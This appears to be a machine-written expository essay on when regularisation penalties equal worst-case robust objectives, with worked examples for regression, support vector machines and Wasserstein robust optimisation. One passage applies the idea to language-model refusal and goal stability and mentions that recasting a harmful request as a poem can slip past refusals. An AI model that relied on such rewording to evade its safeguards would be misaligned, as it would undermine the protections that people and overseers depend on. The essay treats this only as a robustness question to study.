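# When implicit regularisation gives robustness guarantees for learned behaviour

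## Robust objectives, penalties and implicit regularisation

Regularisation techniques make a trained model simpler, or less sensitive to its inputs, than the training data alone would make it. Robust optimisation looks for solutions that still work when the data are somewhat wrong. For some models, applying a standard regularisation technique is the same calculation as protecting against a worst case. Training such a model with that technique therefore also gives a guarantee, meaning a proved bound on how badly the model can do under a stated range of changes.

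A model here is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. The loss measures how wrong the model is on an example, and training searches for weights that make the average loss small. A penalty is an extra term in the loss that discourages some solutions, most often those with large weights. A robust objective adds an imagined adversary who may alter the data, and training then looks for the weights with the smallest loss after the worst alteration. The adversary's changes must be limited because, as Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) point out in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, no solution behaves well against arbitrary changes. The set of changes the adversary may choose from is called the uncertainty set.

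### One line of algebra

Suppose a model multiplies a single input $x$ by a weight $w$, and a high result is bad. The input may be off by at most $\varepsilon$ in either direction. Then

$$\max_{|d|\le\varepsilon} w(x+d) = wx + \varepsilon|w|,$$

because the adversary does best by pushing the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the result. The right-hand side is the original result plus a penalty on the size of the weight. If $x$ is a thermometer reading good to half a degree, a weight of 4 lets the reading error move the result by 2, while a weight of 1 lets it move by only 0.5. Guarding against the shift and penalising the weight are the same act. The algebra works for prediction errors too: if the right answer is $y$, the worst value of $|y-wx|$ is $|y-wx|+\varepsilon|w|$. A proof that a robust objective and a penalised one have the same value or the same solutions is an equivalence,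 or duality.

With several inputs, "at most $\varepsilon$" becomes ambiguous, and a norm settles it. A norm is a rule that gives a list of numbers a single size. The list $(3,-4)$ has size 5 by ordinary length (the $\ell_2$ norm), 7 if one adds up the absolute values ($\ell_1$), and 4 if one takes the largest absolute value ($\ell_\infty$). Each way of measuring the shift leads to its own penalty. That penalty is the dual norm of the weights, the most that a shift of size one can change a linear score. For weights $(3,-4)$:

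| Limit on the shift | Penalty on the weights | Most that a shift of size 1 can add |
|---|---|---|
| Each input moves by at most 1 ($\ell_\infty$) | Sum of absolute weights ($\ell_1$) | 7 |
| The shift has length at most 1 ($\ell_2$) | Length of the weight list ($\ell_2$) | 5 |
| The moves add up to at most 1 ($\ell_1$) | Largest absolute weight ($\ell_\infty$) | 4 |

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) gives the worst squared error on one example in linear regression as $(|y-w\cdot x|+\delta\|w\|_*)^2$, where $\delta$ is the largest allowed shift and $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm. This formula removes the need to search for the worst shift. Expanding the square produces a term that multiplies the penalty by the error, so the result is close to the textbook penalties but not identical.

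For nonlinear models, the corresponding quantity is the Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which a function's output can change with its input. The function $3x$ has Lipschitz constant 3. The function $x^2$ has constant 2 for inputs between −1 and 1, but no finite constant over the whole number line, since it keeps getting steeper. If a loss has Lipschitz constant $L$, shifting the input by $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by at most $L\varepsilon$. This bound is usually an overestimate, because the function may be much less steep near that input.

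### Three things that share a name

So far "regularisation" has meant a penalty written into the loss. According to Kukačka, Golkov and Cremers (2017), older work on neural networks used the term only in this sense. Their paper, *Regularization for Deep Learning*, broadens it to include "any supplementary technique that aims at making the model generalize better", such as changes to the training data, the network's architecture or the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights). Generalising here means performing well on new data of the usual kind, so a technique can count as regularisation without protecting against any worst case.

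Implicit regularisation is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well, without an explicit penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes penalties, which change the objective, from step sizes, starting weights and stopping time, which change the path that training takes. This tendency matters most in an interpolating network, one large enough to fit all its training data with almost no loss. A small example is a linear model with two weights and one training example, with inputs $(2,1)$ and correct output 5. Any weights with $2w_1+w_2=5$ fit perfectly, including $(2,1)$, $(0,5)$ and $(2.5,0)$.

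Gradient descent, the standard optimiser, repeatedly moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In this example every step is a multiple of $(2,1)$, so training that starts from zero weights ends at $(2,1)$, the perfect fit with the smallest ordinary length, even though the loss does not penalise length. This is also the perfect fit most robust to shifts of limited length. A shift of length $\varepsilon$ changes its output by at most $2.24\varepsilon$, against $5\varepsilon$ for $(0,5)$. But it is not the most robust fit when each input can move by $\varepsilon$ separately, because its output can then change by up to $3\varepsilon$, against $2.5\varepsilon$ for $(2.5,0)$. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, proved a version of this for linear classifiers, in which the choice of optimiser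 determines the norm in which the classifier is most robust.

Ribeiro and colleagues also proved that the smallest-norm perfect fit solves the robust objective only up to a threshold radius, which one can compute from the data. In the miniature example the threshold is 2.24, the length of the input $(2,1)$. An adversary with a larger radius can cancel the input and reverse it, and the best defence is then to ignore the input by setting both weights to zero.

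For deep networks, identifying the optimiser's implicit regularisation is itself a research problem. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, treat the trained weights as if they minimised the loss plus an unknown penalty, and solve for the penalty whose slope cancels the loss's remaining slope. On linear regression, the method recovered the quadratic penalty that theory predicts for stopping gradient descent early. They also used it on deep networks with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. They caution that rigorous analysis mostly covers simple settings, and that a good fit does not by itself show that the estimated penalty would reproduce the model. Even with a perfect estimate, a robustness guarantee would also require a proof of which uncertainty set the penalty corresponds to.

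The last thing called implicit regularisation is the effect of adding noise during training. If training adds a random shift with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ to the input, the average squared error becomes $(y-wx)^2+\sigma^2w^2$. The extra term is again a penalty on the weight, but here it comes from averaging over shifts. The average error can be low even if one particular shift causes a large error, and an adversary would pick that shift.

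### From least squares to language models

The link between worst cases and penalties came out of numerical analysis and control engineering. El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, studied how to fit a linear model by squared error when the data are unknown but lie within known bounds. They minimised the largest possible error and found that this amounts to Tikhonov regularisation, an established technique that penalises the squared length of the solution. The worst-case view added an exact bound on the solution's robustness and a principled way to set the strength of the penalty, which a user would otherwise have to choose.

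Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues (1997) reached much the same result independently in *Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties*. Let $A$ be the data matrix, $b$ the observations and $x$ the unknown solution, with errors of size at most $\eta$ in $A$ and $\eta_b$ in $b$. By the triangle inequality, the worst misfit is at most $\|Ax-b\|+\eta\|x\|+\eta_b$. They constructed a pair of errors that reaches this bound by making every contribution point in the same direction, so the bound is exactly the worst case. The term $\eta_b$ is constant and doesn't affect which $x$ is best, so the only penalty is $\eta\|x\|$, which comes from uncertainty in the data matrix.

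In 1997 the aim was to protect the solution of a system of equations, but with language models it is to protect behaviour, and two behaviours make a demanding test. Refusal behaviour is a model's learned habit of declining harmful requests. People who want a refused answer have good reason to look for a wording that gets it, so the adversary in the robust objective is now real. Goal stability is a model's continued pursuit of the same aims after further training or in new situations, where a good average over past tests is weak evidence about the worst case. Models learn both behaviours in training, which often includes a penalty, so it makes sense to ask whether the penalty protects them.

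The penalty in question is usually a KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The starting point is a reference model, written $\pi_0$, to which training ties the new model $\pi$:

$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)},$$

where the sum runs over possible answers $a$. Say the reference model refuses a certain request 90% of the time and the new model refuses it 50% of the time. Counting only "refuses" and "complies" as answers, the divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9)+0.5\ln(0.5/0.1)$, or about 0.51. Swapping the two models gives about 0.37, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. It is also easy to dilute. If refusals collapse like this on one prompt in a thousand and nothing changes on the rest, the average divergence across prompts is about 0.0005, which a penalty on the average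 would hardly register.

### Four conditions for a guarantee

A penalty, written or implicit, protects a learned behaviour only if all of the following hold.

1. There is a stated uncertainty set.
2. The penalised loss equals the worst-case loss over that set, or bounds it from above.
3. Training reaches a solution to which the proof applies.
4. The set contains the changes that matter in use.

A penalty can be implemented without specifying an uncertainty set. But Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, say that one attraction of the robust view is that it identifies the changes a model is protected against. The penalty alone does not identify them, since they also show that a family of different uncertainty sets leads to the same penalty on the length of the weights. The size of the set matters as much as its shape.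 Faghri and colleagues note that if the allowed shift grows without limit, the robust solution eventually gives every input the most common label, which makes its predictions completely stable but useless.

On the second condition, exact equality is best, but an upper bound is enough. For linear regression, Bertsimas and Copenhaver proved that some penalty always gives an upper bound when the uncertainty set is closed and bounded and a norm measures the error. The bound can be very loose. In one of their examples, every entry in the data may shift by up to $\lambda$, and the error is the Euclidean norm of the residuals. The true worst case then lies between the loss with an $\ell_1$ penalty of strength $\lambda$ and the loss with the same penalty at strength $\sqrt{m}\,\lambda$, where $m$ is the number of data points. With 10,000 data points, the two strengths differ by a factor of 100. The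 loss with the weaker penalty may be below the true worst case, so it does not give a guarantee. Bertsimas and Copenhaver also show that, where equality fails, the robust problem and the penalised problem may have no solution in common at any strength of penalty. *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2023) gives upper bounds of this kind for adversaries who reshape the whole distribution of the data.

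Deep networks tend to fail the third condition. The 1997 least-squares objective is convex, so any low point that training finds is the lowest. A deep network's loss is not convex, and Shaham and colleagues say that finding the exact worst change to an input is intractable in general. Their training method instead approximates it with a single step based on the slope of the loss at the original input. This approximation can miss real harm. For example, the loss $x^2$ has slope zero at $x=0$, so the approximation predicts that a shift of $\varepsilon$ does no harm, when it actually raises the loss by $\varepsilon^2$. A low loss against such approximate attacks is often useful evidence of robustness, but it does not bound the worst-case loss. Implicit preferences also matter here. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) reports experiments on linear models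 and deep image classifiers which suggest that the choice of training algorithm affects the final robustness more as the allowed perturbation grows.

A proof can meet the first three conditions and still cover the wrong changes. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example in which the model is the perfect fit with the smallest ordinary length, and an adversary may move every input separately. Their bound on the extra error grows with the square root of the number of inputs, a factor of 1,000 for a million inputs. They also observe that adversarial training (training on examples altered to raise the loss) still leaves large errors on unseen altered examples, often much larger than during training.

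The mismatch is worse for language. Recasting a harmful request as a poem changes nearly every word but keeps the meaning, and there is no particular reason to expect a set of small numerical shifts to the model's input to include that change. It is hard even to write down a candidate set for goals, because it would have to cover situations nobody has thought of.

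## Linear regression and support vector machines: where the equivalence is exact

For linear models, the uncertainty set, the penalty and the proof that they match fit on a page. Regression is the simpler case. Let $X$ be a data matrix with one row per data point and one column per feature (a measured quantity such as age or blood pressure). Let $y$ be the correct outputs and $\beta$ the weights. The residual $z=y-X\beta$ lists the prediction errors, and a norm $g$ measures its size. The adversary may add a matrix $\Delta$ to $X$.

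Bertsimas and Copenhaver measure the size of $\Delta$ by the harm it can do. They take a second norm $h$, which measures the weights, and define the induced norm of $\Delta$ as the largest value of $g(\Delta\beta)/h(\beta)$ over all possible weights. The ball of radius $\lambda$ then contains exactly those matrices with $g(\Delta\beta)\le\lambda h(\beta)$ for every $\beta$. Their theorem is that, over this ball,

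$$\max_{\Delta}\, g(z+\Delta\beta)=g(z)+\lambda h(\beta).$$

(Adding $\Delta$ to the data really subtracts $\Delta\beta$ from the residual, but the ball contains $-\Delta$ whenever it contains $\Delta$, so the sign doesn't matter.)

The proof generalises the 1997 argument for least squares, and one half of it again uses the triangle inequality. Every allowed $\Delta$ satisfies $g(z+\Delta\beta)\le g(z)+g(\Delta\beta)\le g(z)+\lambda h(\beta)$, so the worst case is at most $g(z)+\lambda h(\beta)$.

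The other half needs a single allowed matrix that reaches the bound. Choose a vector $v$ whose dual norm is 1 and which satisfies $v\cdot\beta=h(\beta)$, and set

$$\hat\Delta=\frac{\lambda}{g(z)}\,z\,v^{\top}.$$

This matrix has rank one, so its output is always a multiple of $z$. Applied to $\beta$, it gives $\frac{\lambda h(\beta)}{g(z)}z$, so the residual gets longer without changing direction, and its size becomes exactly $g(z)+\lambda h(\beta)$. The matrix is also allowed, because $v$ has dual norm 1 and therefore $g(\hat\Delta x)=\lambda|v\cdot x|\le\lambda h(x)$ for any weights $x$. If the fit is perfect and $z=0$, any vector of size 1 can replace $z/g(z)$, and the worst error is $\lambda h(\beta)$.

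Take $z=(3,4)$, $\beta=(3,4)$, both norms Euclidean and $\lambda=0.1$. Then $v=(0.6,0.8)$ and

$$\hat\Delta=\frac{0.1}{5}\begin{pmatrix}3\\4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.036&0.048\\0.048&0.064\end{pmatrix}.$$

This adds $(0.3,0.4)$ to the residual, which becomes $(3.3,4.4)$, and the error rises from 5 to 5.5. The increase depends on the direction of the added vector. A matrix of the same size that adds $(-0.4,0.3)$, at right angles to the residual, raises the error only to about 5.02.

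So if the recorded data differ from the true data by any matrix in the ball, these weights have an error of at most 5.5 on the true data. The equality holds for every $\beta$, so someone who stops training early can still compute the exact worst-case error of their weights.

### Ridge, Lasso and a budget for each column

The choice of $h$ determines the penalty. If both norms are Euclidean, the robust objective is $\|y-X\beta\|_2+\lambda\|\beta\|_2$, a form of ridge regression (also called Tikhonov regularisation). If $h$ is instead the sum of the weights' absolute values, the result is a form of the Lasso, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero.

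The Lasso's uncertainty set contains every $\Delta$ whose columns each have length at most $\lambda$. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, proved the equivalence in this form and let each feature have its own limit $c_i$, which gives the penalty $\sum_i c_i|\beta_i|$. A feature with noisier measurements then gets a heavier penalty. The adversary increases the error most by shifting every column along the residual, with signs chosen so that the effects add. In the running example with a limit of 0.1 per column, both columns shift by $(0.06,0.08)$. The residual grows by seven times that shift, and the error rises from 5 to 5.7, an increase of 0.1 times the sum of the weights.

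The adversary also explains why the Lasso drops features. A column is useful only to the extent that it lines up with the residual left by the other columns. If the adversary can make the column perpendicular to that residual by shifting it within its limit, the best weight for that feature is zero. Xu and colleagues also prove that an algorithm that favours sparse solutions (ones with many zero weights) cannot be stable, where stability means that deleting one training example changes the output little. The Lasso's output may therefore change a lot when a single row is deleted, even though the method protects against noise in every column at once.

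There is a wrinkle in calling these methods ridge and Lasso. The textbook versions square the error, and ridge squares the penalty as well. Bertsimas and Copenhaver treat this as a technicality, though they note that keeping the squared loss requires more complicated uncertainty sets. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) derives the match with the standard Lasso for an orthonormal design, in which the columns are perpendicular and have length 1. More generally, the squared and unsquared forms have the same solutions once the coefficient changes, and the change matters to anyone who wants to know how much protection a trained model has. Suppose a Lasso minimises $\|y-X\beta\|_2^2+\mu\|\beta\|_1$ and ends with a non-zero residual $z$. Comparing slopes at the solution gives

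$$\lambda=\frac{\mu}{2\|z\|_2}.$$

With $\mu=1$ and a residual of length 5, the protected radius is 0.1 per column. For ridge, the radius is $\lambda=\mu\|\beta\|_2/\|z\|_2$. In both cases the user sets $\mu$, not the radius, which is known only after training.

The Lasso formula also explains why setting the penalty well requires an estimate of the noise in the outputs for the ordinary Lasso, but not for the unsquared version, called the square-root Lasso. Noisier outputs leave a longer residual, so $\mu$ has to grow with the noise to keep $\lambda$ the same. Ribeiro and colleagues discuss this difference and prove that adversarial training also doesn't require a noise estimate when each input may move separately.

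### Rows instead of columns

Suppose now that each data point, rather than each feature, may move by a distance of up to 0.1. This naturally describes an adversary who tampers with examples one at a time. With weights $(3,4)$, every prediction can move by up to 0.5, so the residual $(3,4)$ can become $(3.5,4.5)$, and its length can grow from 5 to 5.70. A residual of $(5,0)$ also has length 5, but at worst it becomes $(5.5,0.5)$, with length 5.52. The error therefore grows by up to 0.70 in the first case and 0.52 in the second, although the weights and the starting error are the same. A penalty that depends only on the weights cannot equal both numbers. It can only bound them from above, here by 0.71.

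For given weights, only a few directions are the most damaging (here, those in which both errors grow by the same amount). The triangle inequality is an equality only if the residual already points in one of these directions, and Bertsimas and Copenhaver prove that almost all residuals do not.

Equality returns if one adds up the errors differently. With absolute errors, the residuals above go from 7 to 8 and from 5 to 6, a rise of 1 in both cases. With the largest single error, they go from 4 to 4.5 and from 5 to 5.5. Bertsimas and Copenhaver work out the exact conditions for several families of uncertainty sets, assuming at least two data points and an error measured by some $\ell_p$ norm:

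| Limit on the adversary's matrix | Error norms for which a penalty is exact |
|---|---|
| Induced norm built from the same error norm | All |
| $\ell_q$ norm of all the entries together | $\ell_1$, $\ell_q$, $\ell_\infty$ |
| $\ell_q$ norm of the singular values (how far the matrix stretches along its main directions) | $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$, $\ell_\infty$ |
| $\ell_q$ norm of each row separately | $\ell_1$, $\ell_\infty$ |

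The list does not include least squares with a separate limit on each row, which is probably the most common pairing in work on adversarial training.

In practice the gap may not matter much. Ribeiro and colleagues fitted models to data on 442 diabetes patients, with ten measurements each. As they varied the strength of each method, adversarial training with a separate limit on every input gave almost the same weights as the Lasso. They prove an exact match only under extra conditions, including centred data and positive outputs, and even then they have no closed formula for converting the radius into the penalty's coefficient. A user could therefore get nearly the robust weights from the Lasso without knowing what radius they are robust to.

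### One budget for the whole training set

A support vector machine (SVM) sorts inputs into two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, by the sign of a score $w\cdot x+b$. An input's margin is $y(w\cdot x+b)$, which is positive when the input is on the correct side. The SVM uses the hinge loss, $\max(1-\text{margin},\,0)$, which is zero for margins of 1 or more and increases linearly as the margin falls below 1. Training minimises the total hinge loss plus a penalty on the size of $w$.

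Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, showed where that penalty comes from. Their adversary has one budget $c$ for the entire training set and may divide it among the points in any way. If no choice of $w$ and $b$ classifies all the training data correctly, then

$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\;\sum_i\max\big(1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i-\delta_i)+b),0\big)=\sum_i\max\big(1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b),0\big)+c\|w\|_*,$$

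where $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm. The right-hand side is the usual SVM objective, give or take the squaring of the penalty, which again changes only the coefficient.

As before, the proof bounds the rise in loss and then shows that the adversary can reach the bound. Moving a point by $\delta_i$ lowers its margin, and so raises its hinge loss, by at most $\|w\|_*\|\delta_i\|$. Over the whole training set the rise is at most $c\|w\|_*$. The adversary reaches this bound by using its entire budget on a point that is on the wrong side. Such a point exists for every $w$ and $b$ because the data are not separable, and its hinge loss is already positive, so the loss rises by as much as the margin falls.

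Below are five points with $\|w\|_*=1$ and $c=0.6$. The last column shows what happens if every point has its own budget of 0.6.

| Margin | Hinge loss | Shared budget, spent on the last point | Separate budget for each point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| **Total** | **2.2** | **2.8** | **4.0** |

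Under the shared budget, the worst-case loss rises by 0.6, which is exactly $c\|w\|_*$. Under separate budgets it rises by 1.8, because three of the five points can incur extra loss. That number depends on the weights, so no fixed coefficient on the norm gives the exact increase. Using the number of points times $c$ as the coefficient gives a safe upper bound, here 3.0. Xu and colleagues regard this as far too conservative, since it assumes that every point moves in its worst direction at once. They observe that an ordinary SVM often beats classifiers built for separate budgets when the disturbance is non-adversarial noise.

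That is a fair argument about noise, but it doesn't carry over to an attacker who alters inputs after training. Tampering with one input uses up nothing that the attacker needs for the next, so separate budgets describe the situation correctly and the shared budget is too kind. The difference is large. With 10,000 training points and $c=1$, a shared budget spread evenly moves each point by 0.0001. (Limiting the average movement of the data is also the idea behind the Wasserstein balls used for shifts in a whole distribution.)

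The shape of the allowed shift is a separate choice from the budget. In the 2009 journal version, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor remark that standard regularisation in effect assumes a spherical disturbance, equally large in all directions. Their counterexample is a set of photographs taken under varying background light, where every pixel may change a lot but all change by nearly the same amount. Suppose there are two pixels, the total shift has length at most 1, and its departure from uniform brightening has length at most 0.1. The weights $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ have equal length, so the ordinary penalty treats them alike. But the light can change the first score by up to 1.41 and the second by at most 0.14, so a penalty derived from the actual disturbance would be ten times as large for the first.

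All of this concerns the training points. To say something about new data, Xu and colleagues treat a test set as a disturbed copy of the training set and pair each test point with a training point that has the same label and lies within distance $c$. They prove that, if the inputs are bounded and both sets come from the same distribution, the share of points they can pair up approaches 100% as the sets grow, though possibly very slowly. The proof divides the input space into cells of side $c/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, each between 0 and 1, and $c=0.5$, there are about 280 million cells for each label.

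### When every point has margin to spare

The SVM equality depends on the data being non-separable. Without the three lower points in the table, the remaining margins are 3 and 2. The same budget of 0.6 can then reduce the smaller margin only to 1.4, where the hinge loss is still zero. The actual increase in loss is therefore zero, but the penalty still adds 0.6.

The penalised and robust problems can also have different solutions. Let the two points be $x=3$ with label $+1$ and $x=-2$ with label $-1$, and fix $b=0$. The penalised objective is lowest at $w=0.5$, where the second point has a margin of exactly 1 and the adversary can cause a loss of 0.3. The robust objective is zero for every $w$ above about 0.72, because increasing $w$ raises the margins faster than it raises the amount the adversary can subtract from them. So the two problems have no solution in common, even though all these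 weights classify every input identically. The penalised loss is still an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but not a tight one.

Smoother losses behave in much the same way. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, studied logistic regression, whose loss is $\ln(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$, when each pixel of each image can change by up to $\varepsilon$. The worst-case change lowers every margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. This puts the penalty inside the loss, where its effect fades as the margin grows. If $\varepsilon\|w\|_1=0.5$, the attack adds about 0.45 to the loss of a point with margin −2 and about 0.004 to that of a point with margin 5. An ordinary $\ell_1$ penalty of the same strength adds 0.5 for each.

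Goodfellow and colleagues expected the overestimate to be worse in deep networks, and their experiments on handwritten digits were consistent with this. Adversarial training worked well with $\varepsilon=0.25$. An $\ell_1$ penalty on the first layer was too strong even with a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of that value, and left the network with an error above 5% on its training data. Weaker penalties let the network train but did not help.

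*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) disputes how much this matters. For a moderate $\varepsilon$ such as 0.25, the loss stays in its nearly linear part for much of training, where the inner penalty acts like an outer one. The paper also argues that carefully tuning the coefficient makes up for the fact that weight decay, a penalty on the weights, never switches off. That may well be true for accuracy, but a coefficient tuned for accuracy no longer corresponds to a particular size of shift, so it can't provide the number required for the guarantee.

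Kernel SVMs, which are a step closer to deep networks, map each input to a much longer list of features and draw a linear boundary there. Xu and colleagues point out that with some popular choices, such as the Gaussian kernel, the mapped data are always separable, so the penalty is only an upper bound. The budget also limits shifts in the features, while a real attacker changes the inputs. Their paper includes results linking the two, but *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"* (Forghani and Sadoghi, 2013) gives a counterexample to a theorem of this kind. The counterexample does not affect the linear result.

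The theorem usually does not apply to an interpolating network trained for classification, because the network gets every training point right and most of them with margin to spare. (A perfect fit causes no such difficulty in regression, where an error of zero starts to grow with the smallest shift.) The network may still be robust. For a linear classifier, a point keeps its label under any shift smaller than its margin divided by $\|w\|_*$, and on separable data gradient descent without a penalty tends towards the boundary that maximises the smallest of these distances. The robustness of such a classifier depends on the ratio of margin to weight size, which a penalty on the weights alone does not measure.

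## Shifts in the data distribution: Lipschitz and variance penalties

The adversaries so far moved particular data points or added a matrix of errors. These changes are a poor model of the shift when a hospital trains on this year's patients and predicts for next year's, because the new patients aren't altered versions of the old ones. Distributionally robust optimisation instead lets the adversary replace the whole data distribution. Training then chooses the weights that minimise the average loss under the worst distribution in an uncertainty set centred on the training data.

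The literature mostly uses two kinds of set. The first, the Wasserstein ball, contains every distribution reachable by moving the training data a limited average distance. Computer scientists also call the Wasserstein distance the earth mover's distance (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2019, *Regularization via Mass Transportation*). It is the least work needed to turn one heap of earth into another, where work is the amount moved times the distance. With a radius of 1, the adversary may move every example by 1, a tenth of them by 10, or a thousandth of them by 1,000.

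An adversary restricted to an f-divergence ball can reweight the training examples but can't change them, and the new weights can differ from the old ones only by a limited amount. If 1% of the training patients are over ninety, the adversary may be able to raise that share to 5%, but it can't create a patient unlike any in the data.

### The cost of moving the data

Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the loss, now seen as a function of the example. No example's loss can rise faster than $L$ per unit of distance, so an average movement of at most $r$ raises the average loss by at most $rL$:

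$$\max_{Q\,\text{within}\,r\,\text{of}\,\hat P}\;\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\ell]+rL,$$

where $\hat P$ is the training data and $\mathbb{E}$ an average. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give a proof that is hardly longer than this. The penalty is the radius times the Lipschitz constant, and the $\varepsilon|w|$ of the one-input model is the special case in which the loss is a straight line.

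The bound also covers an attacker who can shift each input separately by up to $r$, because the average movement is then at most $r$. *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness* (Cranko, Shi and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general version in which the limit varies from example to example and only its average has to stay below $r$.

### When the bound is exact

The bound is exact if the adversary can use the whole budget at the steepest slope. Cranko and colleagues prove that this is possible when the loss is convex in the data, under mild technical conditions. A convex function's slope never falls as you move outwards along a line, so the adversary can find the steepest slope far away.

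Convexity is more than one needs. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression*, show that equality holds if there is some point $z_0$ from which the average slope to ever more distant points approaches $L$:

$$\limsup_{\|z-z_0\|\to\infty}\frac{\ell(z)-\ell(z_0)}{\|z-z_0\|}=L.$$

The adversary moves a tiny share $s$ of the data a distance $r/s$, so the average movement is $r$. The loss on that share rises by nearly $Lr/s$, which adds nearly $Lr$ to the average loss. The behaviour of the loss closer to the data does not affect this increase.

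For linear models with a hinge or logistic loss and labels that the adversary cannot change, *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2017) shows that the worst-case loss is exactly the average loss plus $r\|w\|_*$. This holds even when the data are separable, because the adversary can move a small fraction of a data point's weight far across the boundary. In the five-point support vector machine example, the worst-case increase in total loss over a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.6 is exactly 3.0, whereas 3.0 was only an upper bound when each point had its own budget.

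Gao and colleagues note that the equality fails if the labels can change too. In regression with an absolute error, it still holds when the adversary can move both inputs and labels, with the penalty $r\max(\|w\|_*,1)$. The 1 is there because moving the label by one unit changes the error by one unit even if every weight is zero.

Squared error has no finite Lipschitz constant, and here the worst case over the ball is infinite: a share $s$ moved by $r/s$ adds roughly $r^2/s$, which grows without limit as $s$ shrinks. The usual remedy is the Wasserstein distance of order 2, which limits the root-mean-square movement and so makes long journeys expensive. For linear regression with fixed outputs, Liu and colleagues quote the exact worst case as

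$$\left(\sqrt{\text{mean squared error}}+r\|w\|_*\right)^2,$$

which has the same minimiser as the unsquared regression problems of the previous section.

*Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (Chu, Lin and Toh, 2024) tabulates about ten published sets of conditions for results of this kind. It points out that a Lipschitz condition alone can't be enough, since any number larger than the true constant also satisfies it. A further condition must guarantee that the adversary can make the loss increase at the rate given by the constant.

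### A loss with a ceiling

Suppose all the data are at $x=0$. The losses $10|x|$ and $\min(10|x|,1)$ both have a Lipschitz constant of 10, so at radius 1 the penalty gives a worst-case loss of 10 for each. This is correct for $10|x|$, but the average of $\min(10|x|,1)$ can't exceed 1 under any distribution.

A formula that Shafiee and colleagues use, known as strong duality, gives the true values without a search over distributions:

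$$\max_Q \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\Big\{\lambda r+\mathbb{E}_{\hat z\sim\hat P}\Big[\max_z\big(\ell(z)-\lambda\|z-\hat z\|\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of distance moved. For $10|x|$, if $\lambda<10$, the loss minus the penalty grows without bound as $x$ moves farther away, so the minimum is at $\lambda=10$ and the value is 10. For the capped loss, the best move at any $\lambda$ up to 10 is to $x=0.1$, where the loss minus the penalty is $1-0.1\lambda$. The total is $1+0.9\lambda$, which is smallest at $\lambda=0$, where it equals 1.

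| Loss, with all data at 0 | Radius | Prediction from the penalty | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10\lvert x\rvert$ | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| $\min(10\lvert x\rvert,1)$ | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| $\min(10\lvert x\rvert,1)$ | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Capped at 1 as far as $\lvert x\rvert=5$, then rising again at slope 10 | 1 | 10 | 10, approached but never reached |

The last row is the condition of Liu and colleagues at work. Moving a thousandth of the data to $x=1000$ costs the full budget and produces an average loss of 9.95. The third row shows that their condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a small enough budget runs out before the loss reaches its ceiling. (They also give a condition for bounded data, but it can only be right for small radii. The capped loss satisfies it, and at radius 1 the equality plainly fails.)

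Cranko and colleagues bound the slack, meaning the gap between the penalised loss and the true worst case, by how far the loss is from convex. Their tool is the convex envelope $\bar\ell$, the highest convex function that never rises above $\ell$. The slack is at most

$$rL(\ell)-\max\big(rL(\bar\ell)-\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\ell-\bar\ell],\,0\big).$$

A convex loss is its own envelope, so the slack is zero. For the capped loss, the envelope is zero everywhere, because a convex function that is bounded above on the whole line must be constant. The formula then bounds the slack by 10, while the true slack is 9. For any loss that is bounded above on the whole input space, the envelope is constant and the bound on the slack equals the entire penalty, so the formula guarantees only that the worst case lies between the ordinary loss and the penalised loss.

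Real inputs are also bounded. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an adversary restricted to genuine images can't move a thousandth of the data a thousand units away. Kuhn and colleagues' equality for convex losses assumes the data can move anywhere. For images, the penalised loss is still an upper bound, but equality would have to be proved another way.

### Small shifts

If the radius is small, the adversary never gets far from the data, and the slope of the loss at the data ought to matter more than the steepest slope anywhere. Gao and colleagues prove this for smooth losses. With the order-2 distance, the worst case is

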